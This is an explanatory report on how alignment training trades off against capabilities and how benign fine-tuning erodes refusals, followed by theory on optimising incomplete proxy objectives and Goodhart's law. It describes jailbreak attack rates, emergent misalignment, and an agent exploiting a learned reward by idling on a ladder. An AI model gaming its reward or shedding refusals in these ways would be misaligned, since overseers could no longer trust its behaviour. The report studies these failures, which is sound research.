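Developers usually teach a language model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests after it has learned most of what it knows. This stage, called alignment training, can make the model forget abilities that the training data don't cover. The effects of alignment training can also fade if a customer later fine-tunes the model on data that contain no harmful requests.

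### InstructGPT and the pretraining term

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by people, trained a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the fine-tuned model's reward on customers' prompts. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

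Without a further correction, the reinforcement learning lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including translation and two reading comprehension tests, SQuADv2 and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an alignment tax, and they worried that it would encourage people to use more capable but unaligned models.

To reduce the tax, they added a term for GPT-3's original training text. The method, PPO-ptx, maximises

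average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ · average of log π(z)

The first average is over customer prompts x and the model's own answers y, and r is the reward. The β term penalizes KL divergence from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The second average is over passages z of pretraining text, so the γ term is a form of replay.

The γ term reduced the drops on every benchmark and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. Raters liked the answers about as much as before. The main PPO-ptx models still trailed GPT-3 on translation, SQuADv2 and DROP. But when Ouyang and colleagues varied γ, they found a value that reversed the drops on SQuADv2 and DROP and lowered the reward only slightly. The preference objective therefore seems to have depended little on reading comprehension.

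Raising the penalty weight β instead greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored either reading score. Using GPT-3 itself as the reference model gave similar results, which suggests that the cause was not any reading ability the original reference model had already lost. A more likely reason is that the penalty, like the one in kickstarting, applies only where the reward is already pushing the model to change.

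### What preference training costs newer models

The tax has not disappeared, but its size varies a good deal. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, measured it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Its loss is −log σ(βm), where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and

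m = log[ π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺) ] − log[ π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻) ]

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, and π_ref the starting model. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one.

Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of answers that people had judged for harmlessness. The general score below is the average of five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, programming and mathematics. The preference score is how often the model gives the preferred answer in a pair a higher probability than the other.

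| Pairs used in training | General score (%) | Preference score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.86 | 45.25 |
| All | 71.44 | 53.92 |
| A random 5% | 75.78 | 52.25 |
| 5% selected by their method | 75.93 | 56.07 |

The model learned more from the selected pairs than from the full set, and its general ability fell by less than a point. Most of the reduction in that loss came from using fewer pairs, since a random 5% did almost as well on the general tests. Selection mattered more for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which lost 1.49 points with all the pairs, 0.70 with a random 5% and 0.13 with the selected ones.

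Kim and colleagues' method avoids pairs on which the starting model already has a strong preference, in either direction. At the start of training, m is zero for every pair, so DPO gives equal weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly and pairs it ranks wrongly. Training on the fifth of the pairs that this criterion rates riskiest lowered general ability by 3.48 points and raised the preference score by only 1.75. Training on the safest fifth lowered ability by 0.08 and raised the preference score by 3.33. Improving preferences evidently did not require a loss as large as 3.48 points, so here too the objective seems mostly neither to reward nor to penalize the loss of ability.

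DPO measures the gap between a preferred and a rejected answer, and a model can widen that gap without making the preferred answer more likely. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports a run in which the average log-probability per token rose by 0.05 for preferred answers and fell by 14.5 for rejected ones. The fall is equivalent, on average, to dividing the probability of each rejected token by about two million. The gap does not determine which other outputs gain the probability that the rejected answers lose.

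### Reasoning gained and refusals lost, then the reverse

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found both losses, of ability and of alignment, in a single sequence of models. They started with s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by fine-tuning a Qwen chat model on worked reasoning. They then safety-trained it on 1,000 examples of either short, fixed refusals or longer reasoning about harmful requests.

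| Model | Average on three reasoning tests (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| Then short refusals | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| Then longer safety reasoning | 56.31 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training more than tripled the model's rate of harmful answers. Training the model on short refusals afterward nearly eliminated those answers, but left it worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. Huang and colleagues concluded that this trade-off seems unavoidable when the two kinds of training are done in sequence.

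A later experiment makes it doubtful that safety training and reasoning have opposed objectives. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a smaller reasoning model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before it was trained on them. Ordinary training on short refusals cut the model's reasoning average from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten examples cut it only to 48.7%. Its average safety score rose from 38.3% to 99.5% with ordinary training and to 96.3% with the rewritten examples. If the two objectives were opposed, the model would not have scored so well on both.

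This fits the earlier finding that a model forgets less when its training targets are close to its own outputs. However, the original examples contained a fixed, very short chain of reasoning, and rewriting may have changed its length as well as its wording. On a second safety dataset, which already contained fuller reasoning, rewriting raised the reasoning average only from 40.7% to 44.1%.

### Harmless data, weaker refusals

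*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) found that fine-tuning on a standard set of harmless instructions raised the rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in a Llama 2 chat model. The loss in such cases is the ordinary SFT loss, averaged over data that *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes as containing no harmful content and no examples of refusal. A model could fit such data perfectly and still refuse everything it refused before, so the loss does not measure whether the model keeps refusing.

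How much fine-tuning weakens refusals depends heavily on the data. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, examined 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned seven of the models on three collections of general instructions and two sets of specialised questions, one in mathematics and one in medicine. Training on general instructions raised compliance with harmful requests by at least ten percentage points in 54 of 63 cases. Training on the specialised questions hardly changed compliance, except in one model whose refusals weakened after the mathematics questions.

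None of the five datasets was meant to teach anything about harmful requests, so the missing term alone cannot explain the difference. General instructions may do more damage because they resemble harmful requests in form, and the model learns to start answering such prompts immediately. Chance also plays a part, since repeating the same training with a different random seed changed harmful compliance by up to 26 points.

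Cao and colleagues tested whether these models had forgotten which requests are harmful. They fitted probes, which are simple classifiers of a model's internal activity, to each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. Using activity at the end of the user's request, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones.

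At the last position before the model begins its answer, however, the separation typically shrank to 38% of its original size where refusals had weakened, compared with 87% where they had survived. The separation was smaller where compliance had risen more. Some change at this position is normal, because the model computes the first word of every answer there. A probe for request length, which is unrelated to harm, also lost accuracy there, but its decline followed the loss of refusals much less closely.

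The results resemble the spurious forgetting that Zheng and colleagues found with invented biographies. As Cao and colleagues acknowledge, a probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. Still, the evidence suggests that developers need only restore the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, without reteaching the model to recognise harmful requests.

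Reinforcement learning may weaken safety less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on answers a program can check improved mathematics and coding while leaving the rate of harmful answers almost unchanged, whereas SFT raised that rate. The paper's theory uses the standard solution, which reweights the reference distribution by reward. If an answer's reward does not depend on whether it is unsafe, the reweighting leaves the share of unsafe answers unchanged. This alone does not explain why refusals also survive on prompts quite unlike those used in training.

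### Six fine-tuning objectives

If the data can stay harmless and still weaken refusals, a different loss on the same data might protect them. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six objectives, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the same settings and between 25,000 and 800,000 tokens of training. The tasks were school mathematics, engineering, legal reasoning and cybersecurity advice. Besides SFT and DPO, they tried:

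- SFT with a KL penalty for leaving the starting model
- ORPO, which adds to SFT a term that favours preferred answers over rejected ones
- conditional fine-tuning, which marks prompts with a control token for safe or unsafe behaviour
- inoculation prompting, which adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to half the training prompts, in the hope that the model will then behave badly only when asked to

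The measure of safety was how often five kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) obtained a harmful answer. With up to 50,000 tokens, the objectives hardly differed. Between 200,000 and 400,000 tokens, the attack success rate rose fastest after SFT and DPO and was lowest after ORPO. On mathematics at 800,000 tokens, the ORPO model solved 60.0% of the problems and attacks on it succeeded 8.7% of the time. The model trained with inoculation prompting solved 73.5%, and attacks on it succeeded 9.3% of the time.

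Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the objective matters little in short training runs but becomes a main influence on safety in longer ones. Their averages over all attacks and training lengths give the claim much less support:

| Objective | Mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| DPO | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 |
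| ORPO | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 |

All figures are percentages of attacks that succeeded, with margins of error between 1.0 and 1.9 points. Outside mathematics, the differences are within those margins. In mathematics, ORPO did have the lowest rate, but the KL penalty, which the paper describes as protective, had the highest. Averaging over training lengths could hide a difference that appears only in long runs, but it would not easily explain why the KL penalty did worst.

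The training data also differed between objectives. The rejected answers for DPO and ORPO included unsafe ones, so these losses contained a term for safety that SFT lacked. ORPO's advantage may come from that term. If so, the experiment is stronger evidence for restoring what the loss leaves out than for any particular form of loss. But DPO had a safety term too, and its attack rate rose much as SFT's did. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that ORPO did better because it also trains the model to imitate the preferred answers, which keeps its outputs closer to those it gave before this training.

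### Losing a safe behaviour or learning a harmful one

A model can give more harmful answers after fine-tuning because it has stopped refusing or because it has learned to cause harm. If the fine-tuning data are harmless, the loss of refusals is usually the more likely cause, since the data contain no harmful answers to imitate and the model could probably have given such answers before its safety training. If the data instead include examples of complying with requests the model should refuse, the fine-tuning objective directly opposes the safety training.

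Vennemeyer and colleagues asked their models questions that test for the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Short training runs barely changed the answers. After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of correct mathematics, models trained with SFT, DPO or inoculation prompting agreed with such traits more often, while ORPO and the KL penalty produced no statistically significant change. Inoculation prompting, which they credit with protecting refusals, did not prevent this drift. Scores for truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias stayed largely stable under most of the objectives.

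They contrast this with emergent misalignment, in which models trained on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, behave badly in unrelated situations. That training rewards harmful outputs, and the model generalizes from them too broadly. Correct solutions to mathematics problems contain nothing harmful to generalize from, so the drift could be a partial return to how the model answered before alignment training, or it could be something new. Comparing the drifted models with the original pretrained model would help distinguish these possibilities, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

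### Teaching the behaviour earlier

Developers cannot choose the loss that customers will use to fine-tune a released model, but they do decide how the model first learns a behaviour. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (May 2026) studied the effect of that decision in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, using models with 135 million and one billion weights. They pretrained each model on web text, trained it on a smaller target dataset of music texts or instructions, and then fine-tuned it on other data. In some runs they also mixed part or all of the target data into pretraining.

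For music, models with and without this early exposure had nearly the same loss on the target data just before the final stage. After fine-tuning on chemistry texts, the models with early exposure had forgotten less. A test at release would not have shown this difference.

The overlapping two-weight example shows how this can happen. The starting weights (1, 1) and (0, 2) both fit the old point exactly, but training on the new point causes forgetting if the weights start at (1, 1) and none if they start at (0, 2).

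Feng and colleagues also held the total amount of target data fixed, because the benefit might have come from seeing that data more often. Moving some of it from the second stage into pretraining made the model slightly worse at the target task before the final fine-tuning, but better at it afterward. They suggest that the second stage produces most of the immediate skill and that seeing the data during pretraining makes the skill last.

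Their theory uses a two-layer linear network and distinguishes "inconsistent" features from "specialised" ones. All the tasks use the inconsistent features, but each task needs different values for them, so later training overwrites the values learned for the target task. The specialised features matter only for the target data, and later training doesn't change them. A feature's strength is the product of two weights, one in each layer. If both weights are zero, their gradients are also zero, so training can't strengthen the feature. If pretraining includes no target data, it leaves the specialised features at zero, and the second stage has to store the new skill in the inconsistent features. Mixing a share α of target data into pretraining gives a specialised feature of strength β an effective strength of αβ, which can be enough for the network to learn it.

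In this report's terms, the later objective is opposed to what the model stores in inconsistent features and indifferent to what it stores in specialised ones. Early exposure does not change that objective, but it leads the model to store some of the skill in specialised features instead.

The experiments measured loss on text rather than refusals, and early exposure did not always help. In the larger model, early exposure to one set of instructions did not noticeably improve the trade-off between remembering the instructions and learning the final task, but early exposure to a broader mixture that included some safety data did. Feng and colleagues also examined a public model with seven billion weights and found about four times less forgetting on examples already familiar to it after pretraining. This is only a correlation, but it held among examples that the model handled equally well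 before the final fine-tuning.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added safety data at different points in pretraining and later fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics to test how well their safety survived. With ordinary sampling, it survived best when the data first appeared about 20% of the way through pretraining. But with SafeBeam, another way of generating answers, it survived best when the data were there from the start.

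## Proxy objectives that leave out part of what people value

A proxy objective is something measurable that people optimise in place of what they want. A training loss that omits a model's old skills is one example. Schools aim at test scores because education is hard to measure, and websites rank posts by clicks because the good a post does is hard to measure. Fine-tuning on a partial loss often damages the skills the loss leaves out. Does maximising other incomplete proxies also damage the things people value that those proxies leave out?

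*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a simple model in which the state of the world is a list of L attributes and people want more of each. A robot receives a proxy utility function that depends on only some of these attributes. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the function C increases with every attribute. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The robot can change the world in any feasible way, and it eventually maximizes the proxy within these constraints.

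### Why the omitted attributes fall to their minimum

Theorem 1 in their paper shows that when the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound. If one of them were still above its bound, the robot could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the robot would not yet have maximised it.

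Their example is a website that recommends content. Four attributes count equally towards true utility: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Users' attention and the space on the page are limited, which the model expresses as

s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² ≤ 100

The designers find the first two attributes easiest to measure and use s₁ + s₂ as the proxy. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the website starts at (5, 5, 5, 5). If the robot treats the two attributes in each pair alike, the state changes as follows:

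| Each attribute in the proxy | Each omitted attribute | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 5.5 | 4.44 | 11 | 19.89 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The first one-unit gain in the proxy lowers true utility by only 0.11, while the last 0.14 lowers it by 1.86. A designer who watched the early results would see a large gain in the proxy and almost no harm.

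True utility falls from the first step because (5, 5, 5, 5) is already the best state the budget allows. If the website started at (1, 1, 7, 7), which uses the same budget, true utility would rise from 16 to 20 and then fall to 14.14. If it started at (3, 3, 3, 3), which leaves much of the budget unused, true utility would start at 12, below the final 14.14, so the website would end up better than it began, although diversity and well-being would still drop to zero.

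Theorem 2 gives a condition under which optimising an incomplete proxy can lower true utility without limit. The condition is that, for every level of true utility u, the affordable states at least as good as u form a compact set when the lower bounds are ignored. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either unaffordable or worse than u. If the condition holds, then for any u, maximising any incomplete proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or below, provided that some omitted attribute has a low enough lower bound. If it does not hold, a robot can fully optimise some incomplete proxy without that result.

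Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the website as a case that meets this condition, but it cannot show unlimited harm. Below zero, the square of an attribute grows as the attribute falls, so cutting it further uses up budget instead of freeing it. Even with lower bounds of −100, the robot would stop at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0). A cost function that Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses for two attributes works better: 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Let true utility be x + y and the proxy x. The outcome then depends on how low y can go:

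| Lower bound of y | Final x | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

The robot can never raise x above 4.33, however much y it gives up. Nearly all of the sacrifice is wasted, but the robot makes it anyway because each cut in y still raises the proxy slightly.

### How far the analogy with forgetting goes

The proof of Theorem 1 relies on a binding trade-off, in which cutting something the proxy leaves out frees resources for something it includes. This makes the proxy an opposed objective. Probability mass always has this trade-off because shares add up to one, so training the mixture model on new data alone drives its old share to zero.

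A network with spare capacity may have no such trade-off. In the separate two-weight example, making the old prediction worse would not improve the new one, and the proof fails at its second step. Theorem 1 therefore does not imply that a large language model must lose its old skills.

When such a network does forget, it usually loses skills as a by-product of updates to shared weights, and the loss of skills stops once the new training loss reaches zero. The robot, by contrast, reduces content diversity because doing so raises the proxy, so a more thorough optimiser reduces it further.

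Returning to each objective in turn can end forgetting, but it does not help when each gain has to come out of something else. In the linear models that Evron and colleagues analysed, alternating between tasks eventually ends the forgetting if some setting of the weights fits them all. Suppose instead that the website's designers alternate between two proxies, one for revenue and engagement and the other for diversity and well-being, and let the robot fully optimise each in turn. The state then switches between (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 7.07, 7.07), and true utility is 14.14 at the end of every round.

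The attributes that a proxy for human values omits are states of the world, such as a community's well-being, whereas the loss terms omitted in training measure a model's skills. A company can restore lost skills by going back to a saved copy of the old weights, but it can't restore a community's well-being that way. It also usually knows which old skills it cares about and can test them, while the designers of a proxy for human values may not know what they left out.

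### Limiting side effects or updating the proxy

The first of two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine requires the robot to keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. If the proxy weighs the included attributes as true utility does, any gain in the proxy then raises true utility by the same amount. From (3, 3, 3, 3), the robot could raise revenue and engagement to 6.40 each and leave the other two at 3, for a true utility of 18.81 instead of 14.14. From (1, 1, 7, 7), it could not improve anything, because the omitted attributes already take up nearly the whole budget and it may not reduce them.

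The nearest equivalent for networks is behavioural cloning, which also depends on knowing what to protect. Designers rarely have a full list of what a proxy omits, so researchers have tried limiting a robot's overall effect on the world. Some methods for reducing forgetting similarly limit how far a network's weights can move.

The second remedy is to update the proxy as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

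(gain in true utility per unit of the attribute) / (cost per unit of the attribute)

In the website example, an attribute at level s has sensitivity 1/(2s), so scarce attributes have the highest sensitivity. At (1, 1, 7, 7), sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for the other two. A proxy made of the most sensitive attributes is safe for a while, as long as the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are equal, and the designers should stop the robot. If the robot might waste resources, no proxy is safe for any length of time, and only switching it off at once rules out a loss.

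Combining both remedies leads to the best state. At each stage the proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the others fixed. From (1, 1, 7, 7), it could first balance revenue against diversity, which brings both to 5, and then do the same with engagement and well-being. The replay method of Smith and colleagues, which favours the most forgotten datasets, is similar. It is easier to apply because old skills already have test questions, whereas finding the sensitivities requires measuring true utility.

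Developers can also limit how hard an agent optimises. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that maximises a fixed proxy for the value of outcomes, minus a KL penalty for departing from a base policy chosen without any knowledge of the world. They prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information about people's preferences can improve on the base policy if the penalty has the right strength. The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy exists but does not help designers recognise one.

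Marklund and colleagues argue that, without the penalty, a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe unless its proxy contains an impractical amount of information. Their lower bound on that information is 1/p times the KL divergence between two coins, where p is the best average chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome. One coin's chance of heads is the lowest acceptable value, and the other's is roughly the value that results from optimising an arbitrary objective. If these values are 0.5 and 0.001 and p is one in a million, the bound is about four million bits, or only half a megabyte. They arrive at prohibitive amounts by supposing that describing one outcome could take terabytes. The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes, or of different groups of outcomes, are independent, so that learning about one gives no information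 about the others. Human preferences have far more pattern than that. They leave open whether continually updating the proxy would prevent a catastrophe.

### Neth's case against proxy optimisation

Neth accepts Theorem 1 and builds a short argument on it. Maximising a proxy minimises everything the proxy leaves out, minimising all of those things is bad, and so maximising the proxy is bad. The second premise needs support, and Neth thinks the compactness condition in Theorem 2 does not provide it.

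Compactness can hold even when the proxy does no harm. In the example with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, suppose the world starts at (2, 2) and y cannot go below zero. Optimizing the proxy then raises true utility from 4 to 4.25. The theorem therefore does not prove that incomplete proxies always end badly, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves state that it requires a low lower bound.

The other reason is that compactness fails for any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. If we compress true utility into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order of the states, the robot's choices remain just as poor, but the theorem no longer applies. Neth is right that ordinary proxy failure does not depend on compactness. But the theorem is about unlimited harm, which a bounded utility function rules out by definition, so the condition suits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's claim.

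Neth proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every state that maximises true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum.
- Actual Balance: some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and every affordable state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

Maximising the proxy fails to reach the best state if Minimal Balance holds, and leaves the world worse than before if Actual Balance holds. Neither condition requires utility to be a precise quantity, because Actual Balance depends only on how states rank and Minimal Balance only on which states are best.

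Actual Balance is a stronger condition than the argument requires. In the website example, the best feasible state with no diversity has a true utility of 17.32. The starting state (1, 1, 7, 7) has only 16, so Actual Balance fails for diversity, and for well-being by the same calculation. But the robot still ends at 14.14, below the starting utility. Under Theorem 1, all the omitted attributes reach their minimum together, so the argument only requires the starting state to be better than every state in which all of them are at their minimum.

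This weaker condition holds only in some cases. It holds in Neth's example of a university department that maximises its number of publications, if the papers are reasonably significant now, because a flood of insignificant ones would be worse. It fails for a website at (3, 3, 3, 3), where the gain from spending the unused budget outweighs the loss. Neth defines ideal proxy loss as the true utility of the best state minus that of the state the proxy leads to, and actual proxy loss as the same difference measured from the present state. At (3, 3, 3, 3) the ideal loss is 5.86 and the actual loss is −2.14. Maximising the proxy is therefore better than doing nothing, but measuring true utility and maximising it directly would be better still if doing so reduced utility by less than 5.86.

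Neth argues that decision theory, which tells people to maximise utility, faces a dilemma. A utility function broad enough to capture what people value is too complicated to write down, and one narrow enough to write down is a proxy that will eventually fail. Neth rejects the reply that people only need consistent preferences, which always correspond to some utility function. Consistency doesn't guarantee that the preferences are good, Neth argues, because an AI system could be perfectly consistent and still kill everyone.

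Neth also doubts the remedy of updating the proxy, because it requires people to measure every attribute at some point, and if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. This objection has less force for forgetting, since developers often use a partial loss because full training costs too much, even though they could test every old skill they care about. Neth prefers what the paper calls chill optimisation: maximising a proxy until things seem to be getting worse, then stopping to look for a better one. This approach requires only a sense of whether things are improving, but even that can be hard to get when harm is delayed or has other causes.

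The paper concludes that decision procedures based on maximising some measure, including cost-benefit analysis and those of effective altruism, are often self-defeating in the long run. That follows only if people keep the same measure and pursue it to the limit. Neth acknowledges that Theorem 1 does not indicate how long the long run is. A government that changes its measures every few years, or a charity that directs a small part of the world's resources, may never get near the point where the proxy fails.

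### Proxies that omit nothing

Neth points out that a proxy can also fail by weighing the right attributes wrongly. On the website, wrong weights do less harm than omission unless they are very wrong:

| Weights in the proxy | Final state | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | (6.32, 6.32, 3.16, 3.16) | 18.97 |
| 10, 10, 1, 1 | (7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70) | 15.48 |
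| 1, 1, 0, 0 | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 |

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, work out the worst case for proxies that rise with every attribute. Optimizing such a proxy always leads to the frontier, where raising one attribute means lowering another, but for any point on the frontier, some such proxy leads there. One of them would take the website to (10, 0, 0, 0), where true utility is 10, lower than the true utility reached with the proxy that omits two attributes. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such proxies exist and have no estimate of how likely training is to produce one.

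A reward can also mislead by counting something extra. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give an example with three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state that earns nothing. From there it can try to move on, and succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. It then reaches an intermediate state that costs 1, where it can stay or go on to the goal. The goal earns a large reward M and sends the agent back to the start. The best policy always moves on and earns on average

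ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, this is 0.97 per step. The worst policy stays in the intermediate state forever and earns −1 per step.

The intermediate state has a bad reward but a high value, because the goal comes next. Suppose the designers' proxy is 97% true reward and 3% value. The intermediate state then scores 1.94 per step instead of −1. An agent that repeatedly goes to the goal averages only about 1.00 on the proxy, since it spends 98% of its time in the common state. Maximising the proxy therefore means staying in the intermediate state, which is the worst policy by the true reward. With these numbers, a mixture with just over 2% value is enough to cause this.

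Time is the binding trade-off here because the shares of time in the three states add up to one, so time spent in the intermediate state can't be spent reaching the goal.

Designers can create a flawed proxy objective unintentionally. In a common method, people compare short stretches of an agent's behaviour, and a program infers the reward from their choices. The program treats these choices as based only on the rewards in each stretch, but people also consider what is likely to happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons between single steps, the inferred reward can equal the value function up to a constant. They cite an agent with a learned reward that stayed at the top of a ladder indefinitely in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The ladder led to a key that would have completed the level, but completing it would have ended the game and stopped the rewards.

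The theorem about slight mixing covers only the three-state example, and they think their definition of mixing is too strict for most real cases. They expect problems when an agent can reach the goal only rarely but can freely return to an earlier stage that looks promising but gives little reward. This reward is already complete, so adding terms to it would not help.

### When an incomplete proxy is harmless

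Theorem 1 does not apply if an agent can raise the proxy without reducing the omitted attributes. However, forgetting in neural networks shows that an optimiser can still damage things it does not need to change. A proxy is safe in this situation if the optimiser also leaves the omitted attributes unchanged.

When increasing the proxy reduces an attribute it omits, the best outcome may still be to reduce that attribute to its minimum. In Neth's example, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Each unit moved from x to y adds 1 to true utility, so the best state has x at its minimum, and maximizing the proxy leads to the same state. A proxy can also be harmless because the omitted attributes have tolerable minimums, or because the agent stops while the trade-offs are still good.

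Another approach is to treat the proxy as the true goal plus an error and study what happens when people select only options with very high proxy scores. This danger is usually called Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are.

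Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the analysis to errors that depend on the goal. When the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for ever higher scores keeps improving the goal. If the two are independent, with variances of 4 and 1, each extra point of score adds about 0.8 points to the goal. The correlation between score and goal among the selected options still shrinks towards zero, so a correlation near zero is not enough to conclude that a proxy has become harmful.

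In their second case, the error is occasionally enormous and the goal rarely takes extreme values, so the highest scores come almost entirely from errors. In their example, large errors also tend to occur where the goal is low, and selecting for higher scores drives the expected goal to its minimum. The website's proxy is protected against this if neither s₃ nor s₄ can be negative, because its error (the proxy minus true utility) is −(s₃ + s₄), which then cannot exceed zero.

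### Systems that do not fully satisfy their objective

All of these results describe an agent that really does maximise its proxy, at least in the limit. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that no trained system does. They give the name Objective Satisfaction Assumption to the common belief that training produces a model which satisfies its objective, and they list three reasons why it fails:

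- Approximation error: the network cannot represent the ideal solution exactly.
- Estimation error: the training data are a limited and often biased sample of what the model will meet.
- Optimisation error: training stops before it finds the best weights for those data.

The three errors add up to the gap between the trained model's loss and the lowest possible loss. Optimisation error can be negative, although Maier and colleagues state that none of the three can be. A model whose training stops short of the best fit to its training data can do better on new data, which is one reason developers stop training early. The total gap still cannot be negative, and in practice it will not be zero.

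The claim is convincing but weak, because the gap it describes may be tiny. The three errors affect omitted values in different ways. Estimation error makes the objective itself less complete, as when a training set lacks examples of an old skill. Optimisation error can protect omitted values when the objective works against them. For example, a robot that stops when the website's proxy reaches 12 leaves true utility at 19.48, and training in the mixture model never quite eliminates the old behaviour in finite time.

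Maier and colleagues also argue that strong Goodhart effects are a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since its errors can grow in any of the many directions that the objective leaves open. Because nobody can tell in advance when more optimisation becomes harmful, they call for limiting it by stopping training early or restricting a model's capacity. But such a limit is hard to set for the same reason. Designers cannot know whether it comes before the harm begins, and a limit that comes much too early gives up gains that could have been made safely. Testing for things the proxy leaves out can narrow down where the harm begins, but only for omissions that someone has thought of.
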